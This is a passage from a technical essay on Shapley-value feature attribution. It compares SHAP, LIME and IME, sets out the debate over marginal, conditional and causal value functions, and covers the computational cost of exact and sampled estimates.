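However, the three properties don't seem to be enough to single out the Shapley values without symmetry. If we always add ticket class first and sex second for the boy in second class on the Titanic from the previous section, his sex gets credit for the whole interaction, and the contributions still add up correctly. This rule is also consistent, because a feature's contribution cannot fall if its effect on every coalition stays the same or rises. Yet its contributions are not the Shapley values, which split the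 interaction equally. Most users will want symmetry anyway, so this gap rarely matters. But an analyst may have a reason to put one feature first, perhaps because it caused the other, and the three properties alone don't rule that out.

The theorem also applies only after the analyst has chosen a value function. SHAP and the 2014 version of IME both define v(S) as E[f(X) | X_S = x_S], where X_S stands for the features in S. But IME assumes that the features are independent, while Lundberg and Lee treat independence only as an approximation. The contributions can differ depending on whether independence is assumed, and each set is "unique" for its own value function.

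### Shapley values from a weighted regression

LIME's objective leaves the weights and the penalty open. Lundberg and Lee found the choice that produces Shapley values. They drop the penalty and give each coalition of s out of M features the weight

π(s) = (M − 1) / [ C(M, s) · s · (M − s) ]

where C(M, s) is the number of coalitions of that size. The Shapley values are then the coefficients that minimise

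Σ π(|S|) · [ v(S) − φ₀ − Σ φᵢ ]²

with the outer sum over all coalitions S and the inner sum over the features in S.

The weight is infinite when s is 0 or M, so the fitted model must exactly match the average prediction and the prediction for the instance. In the sickness example, if hiding a symptom means treating it as absent, φ₀ must be 0 and the two contributions must add up to 2. The symptoms are interchangeable, so each gets +1. The fitted model predicts a score of 1 for a patient with a single symptom, whose real score is 5. It approximates the black box poorly, even though its coefficients are the correct Shapley values.

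The infinite weights in the formula secure efficiency. Symmetry holds because the weights depend only on coalition size, and additivity holds because least-squares coefficients are linear in the predictions. *Explaining by Removing* shows that these three axioms hold for a family of regressions, but that the dummy axiom doesn't hold for arbitrary weights. The weights for intermediate coalition sizes therefore have to be chosen to give irrelevant features a contribution of 0.

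For example, suppose a prediction rises by 1 only when two facts are both known, an applicant's missed payments and her debts. A third feature, her phone model, is irrelevant. Let m₁ and m₂ be the weights on coalitions of one and two features. If the fit has to match both ends, the phone model's coefficient is

φ(phone) = (m₁ − m₂) / [3(m₁ + m₂)]

This is 0 only if m₁ = m₂, and Lundberg and Lee's formula sets both weights to 1/3. If we instead follow LIME in favouring copies close to the instance and set m₂ to twice m₁, the phone model gets −1/9 and the other two features get 5/9 each. Forcing LIME's fit to match the average and the instance is therefore not enough to produce Shapley values.

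Changing the kernel width doesn't make LIME match the Shapley value in general either. In the simplified version of LIME used for the sickness score, an extremely wide kernel gives each member of a two-feature interaction half of it, as the Shapley value does. But it gives each member of a three-feature interaction a quarter, instead of the Shapley value's third. A narrower kernel can correct the three-feature share only by raising the two-feature share above a half. *Explaining by Removing* identifies the result of an extremely wide kernel, which weights all copies equally, as the Banzhaf value. It also shows that putting weight only on the full instance and on copies with one feature hidden gives the one-at-a-time differences that EXPLAIN uses. Changing the kernel width therefore moves LIME between these two ways of dividing an interaction.

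Lundberg and Lee's regression method, KernelSHAP, is LIME with a particular kernel and no limit on the number of features, provided both methods hide features in the same way. But this kernel is not local. With ten features, a coalition with one known feature has a weight of 0.1, the same as a coalition with nine, while a coalition with five has a weight of about 0.0014. LIME's kernel would give far more weight to the coalition with nine known features than to the one with a single known feature. KernelSHAP explains the difference between the average prediction and this one, while LIME with a narrow kernel describes how the prediction responds to small changes.

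### Does the choice of kernel matter?

The 2016 precursor paper compared the two kernels on predictions from two decision trees. For a tree that used 3 of 100 features, LIME's standard kernel changed the size of the contributions. For a tree that used all 10 of its features, it reversed the direction of some effects. Lundberg and Lee explained only one input for each tree, so the comparison shows that reversals can happen but not how often.

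They also compared SHAP with people's own explanations. They showed 30 online participants the sickness score and asked them to divide the credit for it among the symptoms. They asked another 52 to divide $5 among three men in a story, who had answered 5, 4 and 0 questions correctly and won a dollar for each correct answer in the highest score. The Shapley value gives the men $3, $2 and $0. In both cases, the most common human answer agreed much better with SHAP than with the rival methods.

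This is reasonable evidence that people find Shapley values a natural way to divide a total. However, the participants were dividing credit, which is the problem the Shapley value was designed to solve. If Lundberg and Lee had asked how the sickness score would change without the fever, the correct answer would have been a rise of 3, and fever's contribution of +1 would have been a poor guide to that change.

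KernelSHAP also has to sample coalitions when there are many features. Covert (2020), in *Improving KernelSHAP*, compared the original estimator with an unbiased version and found that the original has negligibly more bias but much lower variance.

### What SHAP took from IME

SHAP's central idea comes from IME. The 2016 paper says that it extends the method of Štrumbelj and his colleague, and the 2017 paper lists their sampling procedure as one way to estimate SHAP values. If IME and KernelSHAP fill in hidden values in the same way, they estimate the same numbers and differ only in their sampling error. In 2016, Datta and colleagues published Quantitative Input Influence, an independently developed method whose sampling procedure Lundberg and Lee describe as nearly identical to IME's.

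Lundberg and Lee also credit Štrumbelj and Kononenko with the formula for contributions in a linear model. Lundberg and Lee's version sets φ₀ to the model's intercept, but φ₀ must be the average prediction for φ₀ and the contributions to add up to the model's prediction. The intercept and the average prediction generally differ unless the features average 0.

SHAP's main theoretical additions were the argument from consistency and the link to LIME and the neural-network methods. The regression was new as a way to explain models, but Lundberg and Lee acknowledge that economists had published an equivalent formulation of the Shapley value in 1988. Lundberg and Lee also developed faster approximations for particular types of model, including Deep SHAP for neural networks, and a chart with coloured bars that show how features raise or lower a prediction relative to the average.

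SHAP's software may have contributed as much as its theory to the spread of Shapley values in machine learning. *Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP) for Average Attributions* dates their wide adoption to the 2017 SHAP paper and its Python library.

### One scheme for all four methods

*Explaining by Removing*, which Lundberg and Lee wrote with Ian Covert, classifies 26 explanation methods by three choices: how a method removes features, which model output it examines, and how it summarises the results. EXPLAIN is not one of the 26, but it also fits this scheme.

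| Method | How it hides features | Output it examines | How it summarises the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| EXPLAIN | averages over the feature's values by frequency | one prediction | change when one feature is hidden |
| IME (2009) | trains a separate model for each coalition | one prediction | Shapley value |
| IME (2010) | averages over all possible values equally | one prediction | Shapley value |
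| LIME for images | substitutes a default, such as grey | one prediction | coefficients of a weighted linear model |
| LIME for tables | draws a value different from the instance's own | one prediction | coefficients of a weighted linear model |
| SHAP | averages over the data, with or without regard to the known values | one prediction | Shapley value |

SHAP and IME differ only in how they hide features, so choosing between them means choosing how to hide features. Neither has a better rule for dividing the prediction.

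Every method in the table has the same output, but other methods that remove features can have different ones. In their lecture slides *Removal-based explanations*, Covert and Lee (2022) compare occlusion, which blanks out part of an image and records the change in one prediction, with permutation tests, which randomise a feature and record the loss of accuracy over a whole data set. Both remove one feature at a time, but occlusion explains a single prediction while permutation tests explain the model.

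LIME for tables fits the scheme least well. When it hides a categorical feature, it excludes the instance's own value, so the result still depends on that value. In the earlier example of rare missed payments, a clean record contributed only +0.015 when hidden values followed their actual frequencies. LIME would replace the clean record with a missed payment every time, so the clean record's contribution would be the full difference between the two predictions, +0.30. *Explaining by Removing* concludes that LIME doesn't fully remove features from tabular data.

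*How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) still uses the scheme to relate SHAP, LIME and permutation importance. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, propose a different list of five choices: a value function, a reference point, a path, a distribution of perturbations and a rule for conserving credit within a network. The two lists are compatible for the methods in the table. The value function covers both how a method hides features and which output it examines, and the distribution of perturbations covers LIME's choice of copies and weights.

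The other choices are needed for methods that don't remove features at all. Integrated gradients, for example, adds up the model's gradients (its rates of change with respect to each feature) along a path from a reference input to the instance. The removal scheme still describes EXPLAIN, IME, LIME and SHAP well, but it doesn't cover every method that produces additive contributions. Sarpong and Commey's taxonomy is less recent than its date suggests, because their planned search ended with papers from 2024 and they added only one from 2025.

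## What does it mean to leave a feature out?

IME and SHAP both estimate what a model would predict if some of its inputs were unknown. The model still needs a value for every input, so the analyst has to simulate the unknown ones, and how they are simulated can determine which features get credit for a prediction.

### Four ways to simulate an unknown value

The simplest way is a fixed baseline, where a single reference instance x′ supplies all the missing values:

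v(S) = f(x_S, x′_rest)

Here x_S stands for the known values and x′_rest for the baseline's values of all other features. Sarpong and Commey list common baselines, such as all zeros, the population mean or a blurred copy of an image. The contributions then explain the difference between the predictions for the instance and the baseline. A feature with the same value in both always gets a contribution of 0, so the baseline has to be a comparison the reader cares about.

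The marginal value function replaces the single reference instance with background data, usually a sample of the training data:

v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)]

To estimate the model's average output when only the features in S are known, an analyst takes a background instance, overwrites the features in S with their known values, and runs the model, then repeats this for many background instances and averages the results. The hidden values are drawn without regard to the known ones, but methods differ in how they draw them. Drawing all the hidden values from the same background instance preserves the relationships among them. Quantitative Input Influence instead draws each one separately, and the 2010 version of IME gives every possible value the same weight.

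The conditional value function averages only over instances that share the known values:

v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]

Suppose we know only that a loan applicant is 22. The conditional version fills in her employment history from other 22-year-olds, while the marginal version draws it from applicants of all ages and may give her 30 years of work experience.

Retraining, which the 2009 version of IME used, avoids filling in values:

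v(S) = f_S(x_S)

where f_S is a new model trained on the features in S alone.

Sarpong and Commey point out that the marginal and conditional versions agree in general only when the features are independent. In *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019) remark that independence is very rare in observational data.

### Two features that are always equal

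*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) shows how much the choice matters with a small example. Two binary features are always equal, so only the instances (0, 0) and (1, 1) occur, each with probability 1/2. The model is f(x₁, x₂) = x₁, which does not depend on x₂. For the instance (1, 1) it predicts 1, which is 1/2 above the average prediction.

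With two features, the Shapley value of x₁ is

φ₁ = ½[v({1}) − v(∅)] + ½[v({1, 2}) − v({2})]

and the formula for φ₂ is the same with the features swapped. The marginal and conditional versions disagree only about v({2}), the prediction when x₂ is known to be 1 and x₁ is hidden. The marginal version draws x₁ without regard to x₂, so x₁ is 1 half of the time and v({2}) = 1/2. In the conditional version, x₂ = 1 implies x₁ = 1, so v({2}) = 1. The table adds the other two methods, with (0, 0) as the fixed baseline. For retraining, it assumes that the outcome always equals x₁ and that each new model learns this perfectly.

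| Value function | v(∅) | v({1}) | v({2}) | v({1, 2}) | φ₁ | φ₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed baseline (0, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Marginal | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Conditional | 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Retraining | 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

The conditional version gives half the credit to x₂, a feature that the model ignores. The dummy axiom still holds, because x₂ changes the value of a coalition in the conditional game. Janzing and colleagues conclude that a non-zero conditional contribution doesn't show that the model depends on the feature.

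Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, found the same effect in real data. They trained a linear model on the records of 442 diabetes patients, and it used only three of the ten features. The conditional version still gave non-zero contributions to the other seven. They warn that someone checking a model for fairness could wrongly conclude that it uses a feature its developers deliberately excluded.

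### Inputs that never occur

The marginal version has the opposite fault. To calculate v({1}) and v({2}), it runs the model on (1, 0) and (0, 1), which never occur. This does no harm when f = x₁, but consider a second model:

g(x₁, x₂) = 11x₁ − 10x₂

g makes the same predictions as f on (0, 0) and (1, 1), so no test on real data could distinguish the two models. But g predicts 11 on (1, 0) and −10 on (0, 1). For the instance (1, 1), the marginal contributions are +5.5 and −5 for g, and 1/2 and 0 for f. The conditional contributions are 1/4 and 1/4 for both models.

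f and g fit the data equally well, so a learning algorithm could settle on either for reasons unrelated to the task. *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues, 2020) describes the general case. Whenever features constrain each other, many formulas agree on every realistic input. The conditional version gives all of them the same explanation, while the marginal version can explain each one differently. The problem is worse for neural networks, which often behave erratically on inputs unlike their training data. If the input is an image of a handwritten digit, the marginal version keeps some of its pixels and fills in the rest from other digits, and the result may not look like a digit.

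Frye and colleagues tested how often this leads to a wrong explanation. They generated 10,000 instances with 20 features, all of them noisy readings of one hidden binary value. In 1% of the instances, the first five features were readings of the opposite value, which made these instances outliers. They trained a model that detected the outliers with 100% accuracy, and counted an explanation as wrong if the first five features did not receive the five largest contributions. A quarter of the marginal explanations were wrong when there was very little noise, and two thirds at the highest noise level. The conditional version had a far lower error rate.

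The marginal version did badly because mixing values from two instances often creates an outlier. The model then detects an outlier even when the first five features are hidden, and the method attributes this to the other features. This is strong evidence against using the marginal version to explain why an instance is unusual. It probably overstates the problem for other tasks, because this model was built solely to detect broken correlations. Frye and colleagues also knew the exact distribution of their artificial data, which made the conditional version easy to calculate.

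The reliance on unrealistic inputs also means that a clean explanation is no proof that a feature is unused.

However, how a model behaves on unrealistic inputs can matter. Suppose x₁ and x₂ come from two sensors on the same door, and both read 1 when it is open. As long as both sensors work, f and g make the same predictions. If the second sensor fails and reads 0 while the door is open, f still predicts 1 but g predicts 11. An engineer could have seen from the marginal contributions of +5.5 and −5 that g depends heavily on the sensors agreeing, but the conditional contributions don't show this.

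### Should an explanation respect dependence between features?

Aas and colleagues argue that the way a feature is left out should account for dependence between features. KernelSHAP assumes independence, so it calculates the marginal version instead of the conditional one in SHAP's definition. Aas and colleagues consider this an approximation that can be badly wrong, even for a linear model, and they extended KernelSHAP to account for dependence. They report that their estimates are closer to the true Shapley values. By "true" they mean the values that follow from the conditional definition, so their result supports their estimates but doesn't show that the conditional definition is the right one to use.

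They argue for the conditional expectation because v(S) should be the best guess of the prediction from the known values, and the conditional expectation has the smallest average squared error. *Explaining by Removing* makes the related argument that conditional removal is the only approach consistent with the standard axioms of probability. In the example of the equal features, when x₂ is known to be 1, the marginal version gives an expected prediction of 1/2, which is wrong as a forecast because f predicts 1 for every real instance with x₂ = 1.

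Janzing and colleagues reply that v(S) was never meant to be a forecast. They distinguish an applicant's real income from the number that someone enters in the income field. Entering a different number changes the program's input but nothing else about the applicant. To measure the effect of some inputs on the output, we should therefore set them to their values in the instance and leave the distribution of the other inputs as it was. In the notation that the computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced for interventions, this gives

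E[Y | do(X_S = x_S)] = E[f(x_S, X_rest)]

where Y is the program's output and "do" means that someone sets the inputs instead of merely observing them. The right-hand side is the marginal value function. The argument requires no knowledge of what causes what among applicants, because the only causal fact it uses is that a program's inputs determine its output. Janzing and colleagues conclude that KernelSHAP calculates the right quantity and that Lundberg and Lee's definition is wrong. They therefore consider attempts to "improve" SHAP, like that of Aas and colleagues, to be a mistake.

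This reply is convincing if the question is how the program responds to its inputs, but it doesn't make the program's response to an impossible applicant any more useful to a loan officer. Janzing and colleagues think the function's behaviour is what needs explaining. *InstaSHAP* (2025) favours the conditional version, arguing that fixed baselines and the marginal version give too much weight to the model's algebraic structure and too little to the statistical structure of the data.

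Sundararajan and Najmi also reject the conditional version, but they prefer a fixed baseline to the marginal one. One of their examples has two independent features, each either 1 or 2, and the model f = x₁ + x₂. If x₁ is 2 in 90% of instances and x₂ is 2 in half of them, the contributions for the instance (2, 2) are 0.1 for x₁ and 0.5 for x₂ under both the marginal and the conditional version. Sundararajan and Najmi object that the contributions should be equal, because the model treats the two features identically and both have the same value here. With the baseline (1, 1), each feature gets 1. Janzing and colleagues answer that the rarer value does more to explain why the prediction differs from the average. They seem to be right if the reader wants a comparison with the average, but a fixed baseline is better for comparing two particular applicants.

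### The conditional version needs a model of the data

Calculating conditional contributions requires knowing how the features depend on each other for every coalition, which analysts rarely do. Sundararajan and Najmi show that if analysts simply average over the training instances that match the known values, features can get equal contributions regardless of how the model uses them. Suppose that each of the three values in Ana's loan file (missed payments, debts and income) occurs nowhere else in the data. Knowing any one of them then singles out her file, so whichever feature joins first gets the entire gap of −0.25 between her prediction and the average. Each feature joins first equally often, so each gets about −0.083.

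In the diabetes data, adding a tiny amount of noise made all ten contributions identical. Sundararajan and Najmi reduced the problem by counting nearby values as matches, but the contributions then depended on how close a value had to be to count.

This is a flaw in the estimate, not in the conditional expectation itself. Aas et al. and Frye et al. use statistical models to estimate the conditional expectations without needing exact matches. But this adds a second model to the explanation, so a reader can't easily tell which of the two models produced an unexpected contribution.

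If both models are good, the conditional version reflects the data more than the model being explained. Frye and colleagues show that as a classifier's predictions approach the true probabilities, v(S) approaches the true probability of the outcome given the features in S. They checked this on survey data with a random forest that used ten binary features recording the use of other drugs to predict whether a person had taken LSD. They also trained a separate forest for each of the 1,024 coalitions. Averaged over the data, the conditional contributions for the original forest agreed with those from retraining.

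This agreement holds only if the retrained models are flexible enough to capture whatever can be predicted from the remaining features. *How important are the genes to explain the outcome* (van de Wiel, Goedhart and colleagues, 2026) warns that retraining can give incorrect contributions if every smaller model keeps the form of the original. Suppose a prediction depends on the square of a tumour's stage, and a patient's genes influence the stage. A model retrained without the stage, with only a linear term for the genes, can't represent their curved effect on the outcome.

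### Choosing by purpose

In *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020), Hugh Chen and colleagues argue that neither version is better in general. In their view, the marginal version suits credit scoring, where an applicant wants to know which inputs affect her score, and the conditional version suits biological research, where researchers want to find genes related to a disease.

The case for the conditional version in biology is clearest when a model uses only a few of many correlated genes. The marginal version gives 0 to every gene the model doesn't use. Some of those genes carry almost the same information as one it does use, and a biologist could wrongly dismiss them. But the zeros are correct for a programmer who wants to know which measurements the software needs.

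Also in 2020, Kumar and colleagues criticised both versions in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*. The marginal version relies on unrealistic inputs, while conditional contributions depend on which redundant features are included. In the example with equal features, x₁ has a conditional contribution of 1/2 if it is the only feature in the data. Adding one copy that the model ignores reduces this to 1/4, and adding a second reduces it to 1/6, although the model hasn't changed. Kumar and colleagues add that fixing these problems requires causal reasoning, which brings its own complications.

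Explaining dependent features as a group avoids part of the problem. Aas and colleagues propose a way to combine the contributions of dependent features, and van de Wiel and colleagues treat a patient's genes as a single feature. In the example, the pair of equal features gets 1/2 under both the marginal and the conditional version. More generally, the two versions agree exactly if the groups are independent of each other and each joins as a single player. However, the explanation no longer distinguishes between the members of a group.

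Researchers disagree about which version is the usual one. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) calls the conditional version standard, while van de Wiel and colleagues (2026) describe the marginal version as more commonly used. A chart labelled "Shapley values" is therefore hard to interpret without a stated value function.

### What IME's algorithm calculates

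The 2014 version of IME has the same mismatch as SHAP: Štrumbelj and Kononenko define v(S) conditionally, but their sampling algorithm assumes independent features.

The algorithm picks a random order of the features and a random instance w. It then builds two mixed instances that take the features before feature i from x and the features after it from w. Feature i itself comes from x in one and from w in the other. The difference between the two predictions is one sample of the contribution of i, and the algorithm averages many such samples.

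When f = x₁, changing x₂ never changes the prediction, so every sample for x₂ is 0. The algorithm therefore returns the marginal contributions, 1/2 for x₁ and 0 for x₂. If the two features are always equal, the paper's definition instead gives 1/4 for each. Štrumbelj and Kononenko prove that their estimates are correct on average, but the estimates match the definition on average only if the features really are independent.

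The later R package ExplainPrediction lets users choose how to generate w. Robnik-Šikonja lists three generators: one based on a random forest, one based on a radial basis function network (a neural network built from bell-shaped functions), and one that draws each attribute independently. The first two can produce more realistic instances. But mixing a realistic w with x can still produce an unrealistic instance. For example, if w is (0, 0) and x is (1, 1), the result can be (1, 0). To avoid this, the generator would have to take the known values into account. Robnik-Šikonja names context-dependent sampling as a possible improvement, which suggests that the package's generators don't take those values into account.

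### Adding knowledge about causes

An applicant who wants to improve her chances may need an answer that neither the marginal nor the conditional version provides. Suppose missed payments lead to late fees, which increase debts, and the bank's model uses only debts. The marginal version gives missed payments a contribution of 0, although paying on time would have kept her debts lower. The conditional version gives them a nonzero contribution, but it would do the same if missed payments and debts were correlated for some other reason.

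Causal Shapley values, which Heskes and colleagues proposed in 2020, use the value function

v(S) = E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)]

Here "do" means intervening in the world rather than changing the program's input fields. The hidden features respond if the known ones affect them, and otherwise keep their usual distribution. *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025) calls this version "interventional", but Sarpong and Commey use that name for the marginal version.

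Asymmetric Shapley values, which Christopher Frye and others proposed in the same year, keep the value function but restrict the orders in which features join. The method deliberately gives up the symmetry axiom by requiring a cause to join before its effects. Van de Wiel and colleagues give an example with genes G, disease state D and a confounder C (a further variable related to the others), where G affects D. Of the six possible orders, only GDC, GCD and CGD are allowed, so the disease state gets credit only for what it adds once the genes are known.

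For the model f = x₁ and the instance (1, 1), the results depend on why the two features are equal. The asymmetric column uses the conditional value function.

| Why the features are equal | Causal: φ₁, φ₂ | Asymmetric: φ₁, φ₂ |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ causes x₂ | 1/2, 0 | 1/2, 0 |
| x₂ causes x₁ | 1/4, 1/4 | 0, 1/2 |
| something else causes both | 1/2, 0 | 1/4, 1/4 |

If x₂ causes x₁, the asymmetric version gives all the credit to x₂, which the model never reads. This makes sense as an account of where the prediction originated, but it would badly mislead someone who wanted to know which features the model uses.

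Van de Wiel and colleagues apply the asymmetric version to data on 845 patients with colorectal cancer. Adding genes to a model that already contains the disease state often improves its predictions very little, which can make the genes look irrelevant even when they influence the outcome through the disease. In a small simulation, requiring the genes to join first raised their importance from half that of another variable to twice that. The predictions were the same in both cases, so the change came from the assumption about causes. Van de Wiel and colleagues use the conditional version because the marginal one ignores dependence between features, which they consider inconsistent with assuming that one feature affects another.

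Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention*, criticize all of these versions. In the late-fees example, suppose the bank's model now uses both missed payments and debts. The marginal version ignores the effect of missed payments on debts. The conditional version gives debts credit for missed payments, their own cause, because high debts are a sign of missed payments. The asymmetric version always adds missed payments before debts, so missed payments never get a share of any interaction between the two. Sun and colleagues also object that causal Shapley values set debts to a high level without the missed payments that helped to produce them. This objection seems weaker, because an intervention is meant to set a value regardless of its usual causes.

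Sun and colleagues' alternative, DAG-SHAP, starts from a diagram in which arrows lead from causes to effects without forming loops. It treats the arrows, rather than the features, as the players. When the model uses both missed payments and debts, the arrow from missed payments to debts and the arrow from missed payments to the prediction can join separately. Missed payments can therefore share in any interaction with debts and also get credit for raising them. Sun and colleagues show that DAG-SHAP is the only method that satisfies four properties, but they chose these properties to capture what they found lacking in earlier methods.

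Every causal version also needs a correct diagram or at least a correct causal order, and an analyst often can't work one out from data alone. In the equal-features example, all three causal explanations produce exactly the same data. An analyst who is unsure which one is right could calculate the contributions under each and report how much they differ.

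## How are Shapley contributions computed?

The value function determines each feature's contribution, but calculating the contributions exactly can take impractically long. Exact calculation is practical for inputs with few features and for some types of model. In other cases, analysts estimate the contributions from a sample of coalitions.

### Why exact calculation takes so long

Shapley values depend on all 2ⁿ coalitions of the n features, about a million for 20 features and a billion for 30. Under the marginal value function, each v(S) is also an average over background data, so computing them with 20 features and 100 background instances takes about 105 million predictions.

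An analyst who can only query the model must evaluate every coalition to compute the contributions exactly. Each v(S) enters the contribution of every feature, with a plus sign for the members of S and a minus sign for the others. Skipping even one coalition on which the model behaves unpredictably would therefore make all the contributions wrong. Faster exact methods must use information about the model's internals.

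Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues (2020), in *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations*, worked out which types of model allow this. They show that calculating the Shapley values is essentially as hard as calculating the model's average prediction if the features are independent. One half of the proof uses the fact that the contributions add up to the prediction minus the average prediction, so anyone who has the contributions can work out the average.

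The other half starts from average predictions and recovers the contributions. Suppose each feature takes its value in the instance with probability p. Van den Broeck and colleagues raise this probability to (p + z)/(1 + z), where z is a positive number, and calculate the average prediction again. In the "1 OR 1" example, p is 1/2 for both inputs, and the new average multiplied by (1 + z)² is

3/4 + 2z + z²

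Each coefficient is the sum of the values of all coalitions of one size. Here the sums are 3/4 with nothing known, 1 + 1 with one input known, and 1 with both known. Averages at n + 1 different values of z are enough to solve for all the coefficients. The Shapley formula weights coalitions only by their size, so these sums are enough to compute the contributions. To find one binary feature's contribution, the procedure runs twice on the remaining features, once with that feature held at 1 and once at 0.

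| Model | Assumption about the features | Exact Shapley values |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression, decision trees, sums of trees | independent | polynomial time |
| Logistic regression, naive Bayes, neural networks with sigmoid units | independent | #P-hard |
| Even a model that just returns one feature | dependent, in the pattern that naive Bayes assumes | NP-hard |
| Even a model that just returns one feature | distributed as in the data set itself | #P-hard |

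Polynomial time means the running time grows like a fixed power of the input size instead of doubling with each new feature. Nobody knows a polynomial-time method for any NP-hard problem. A #P-hard problem is at least as hard as counting the solutions to such a problem, which is probably even harder.

The result for logistic regression applies only to contributions to the predicted probability. The log-odds are a linear function of the features, so their contributions follow directly from the formula for linear models. An analyst can therefore avoid the difficulty by explaining the log-odds instead, if the reader can understand them.

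The last two rows concern the conditional value function. Calculating exact conditional contributions from a data set is #P-hard, even though averaging a model's predictions over the same data takes only a single pass. *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (2025) reports settings in which conditional Shapley values are NP-hard to compute while marginal and fixed-baseline values take polynomial time. For neural networks, even fixed-baseline values are hard to compute.

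The same paper finds that Shapley values are easier to calculate for tree ensembles that average their trees' numerical outputs than for those that take a majority vote. Because Shapley values are additive, an analyst can explain each tree separately when the outputs are averaged, but not when the trees vote.

These results describe how the difficulty grows in the worst case. They don't rule out a quick answer for a particular model.

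### IME's sampling algorithm

IME uses sampling to avoid evaluating all 2ⁿ coalitions. For each sample, it draws a random feature order and a random background instance w, then measures how much the prediction changes when feature i switches from its value in w to its value in x. Features before i in the order take their values from x, and features after it take theirs from w. The average of these differences is the estimated contribution of feature i. The algorithm never calculates v(S) for any coalition. Each sample uses a single background instance instead of the full average, and the resulting errors cancel out over many samples.

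The "1 OR 1" example is small enough that we can list every possible draw. Two orders and four background instances make eight equally likely pairs. The table gives the difference for the first input.

| Background instance w | First input comes first | First input comes second |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (1 OR 0) − (0 OR 0) = 1 | (1 OR 1) − (0 OR 1) = 0 |
| (0, 1) | (1 OR 1) − (0 OR 1) = 0 | (1 OR 1) − (0 OR 1) = 0 |
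| (1, 0) | (1 OR 0) − (1 OR 0) = 0 | (1 OR 1) − (1 OR 1) = 0 |
| (1, 1) | (1 OR 1) − (1 OR 1) = 0 | (1 OR 1) − (1 OR 1) = 0 |

One pair gives 1 and the other seven give 0, so the mean is 1/8, which matches the contribution from IME's exact formula. A real run draws pairs at random instead of listing them all, so its estimate varies around 1/8.

How many draws are enough depends on how much the differences vary. If σ² is their variance, e the largest acceptable error and Z the normal-distribution value for the desired confidence (about 2.58 for 99%), the required number of samples is

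m = Z²σ² / e²

For a model whose output lies between 0 and 1, the variance of the differences is at most 1, reached when half of them are +1 and half are −1. Štrumbelj and Kononenko calculate that this worst case needs about 65,000 samples per feature for an error below 0.01 with 99% confidence. In the OR example the variance is 1/8 − (1/8)² = 7/64, so about 7,300 samples are enough. Halving the acceptable error quadruples the number of samples needed.

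The number of samples needed per feature depends on the model, not directly on the number of features. A model that has learned little needs few samples because its output hardly changes. Across the 23 data sets in the 2010 experiments, the largest variance for any feature was 0.44, which corresponds to about 29,000 samples. On the artificial data sets, where the exact contributions were known, about 1,000 samples per feature gave a reasonably small error.

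Total computation time still rises with the number of features, since each feature needs its own samples and models often take longer to process larger inputs. On the Arrhythmia data set, which has 279 features, explaining one prediction of a boosted naive Bayes model took more than an hour on an ordinary laptop of the time. The sampled differences in prediction varied less on this data set than on any other, so the delay came from the number of features and the slow model.

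An error of 0.01 also matters more with 279 features than with four, because many of the contributions will be smaller than that. IME estimates each contribution separately, so they don't add up exactly to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction. If each estimate just meets the 99% standard and the errors are independent, the total for 279 features will typically be off by about 0.06.

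### Getting more from each prediction

In their 2014 paper, Štrumbelj and Kononenko improved the sampling in two ways. Quasi-random sampling replaces independent random draws with a Sobol sequence, which spreads the draws more evenly over the possibilities. Adaptive sampling first takes a minimum number of samples for every feature, estimates the variance of each feature's samples, and then gives each further sample to the feature where it will reduce the expected error most. Both methods reduced the error for a given number of samples, but adaptive sampling reduced it much more, and combining the two worked best. With adaptive sampling alone, they could explain predictions in real time for a few dozen features.

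Adaptive sampling can miss a feature that matters rarely but strongly. In the OR example, the first ten samples for an input are all 0 about 26% of the time. The estimated variance is then 0, and the algorithm stops sampling that input as long as the samples for any other input vary. Its estimated contribution stays at 0 instead of 1/8. With a minimum of 30 samples this happens less than 2% of the time, so the minimum shouldn't be too small.

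KernelSHAP reduces the number of predictions differently, by fitting its weighted regression to a sample of coalitions. Each coalition helps to estimate all the contributions at once, whereas IME needs separate samples for each feature. The regression also forces the contributions to add up exactly.

*Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling* (Musco and Witter, 2024) describes two further refinements in the SHAP software library's version. When it samples a coalition, it also evaluates the complementary one, so each feature is known in exactly one of the two. If the evaluation budget allows, it evaluates every coalition of a given size once instead of drawing some of them repeatedly.

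Musco and Witter's method, Leverage SHAP, changes how often each coalition size is sampled. KernelSHAP draws coalitions of size s with probability proportional to 1/[s(n − s)], so with 100 features it draws size 1 about 25 times as often as size 50. Musco and Witter point out that this choice is only a rule of thumb. They calculate each coalition's leverage score, a standard measure of how much a data point can affect a regression. The scores are the same for all coalitions of a given size and add up to the same total for every size. Leverage SHAP therefore picks a size uniformly at random, then a random coalition of that size. It reweights the sampled coalitions so that the regression still estimates the Shapley values.

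With this method, the number of coalitions needed to guarantee a given accuracy grows only slightly faster than the number of features n, roughly as n log n. The guarantee directly concerns the fit of the regression, and it allows larger errors in the contributions when an additive formula fits the coalition values badly, as it does when features interact strongly. In the experiments, the estimates were also less accurate in these cases.

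Musco and Witter compared the methods on eight data sets, using tree models for which they could calculate the exact values. They report that Leverage SHAP had about 50% less error on average than the library's KernelSHAP. With ten sampled coalitions per feature, the reduction in mean error ranged from 29% to 92%, excluding one data set so small that both methods could evaluate every coalition. These are squared errors, so a 50% reduction makes the typical error about 30% smaller. Pairing each coalition with its complement had a larger effect, cutting the squared error to about a quarter or less. Leverage scores therefore improve on the library's version, but by less than the refinements it already contains.

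### TreeSHAP

Sampling is often unnecessary for tree models. TreeSHAP, developed by Lundberg and colleagues, calculates contributions exactly from the structure of the trees, so it is not strictly a black-box method. Its two versions use different value functions.

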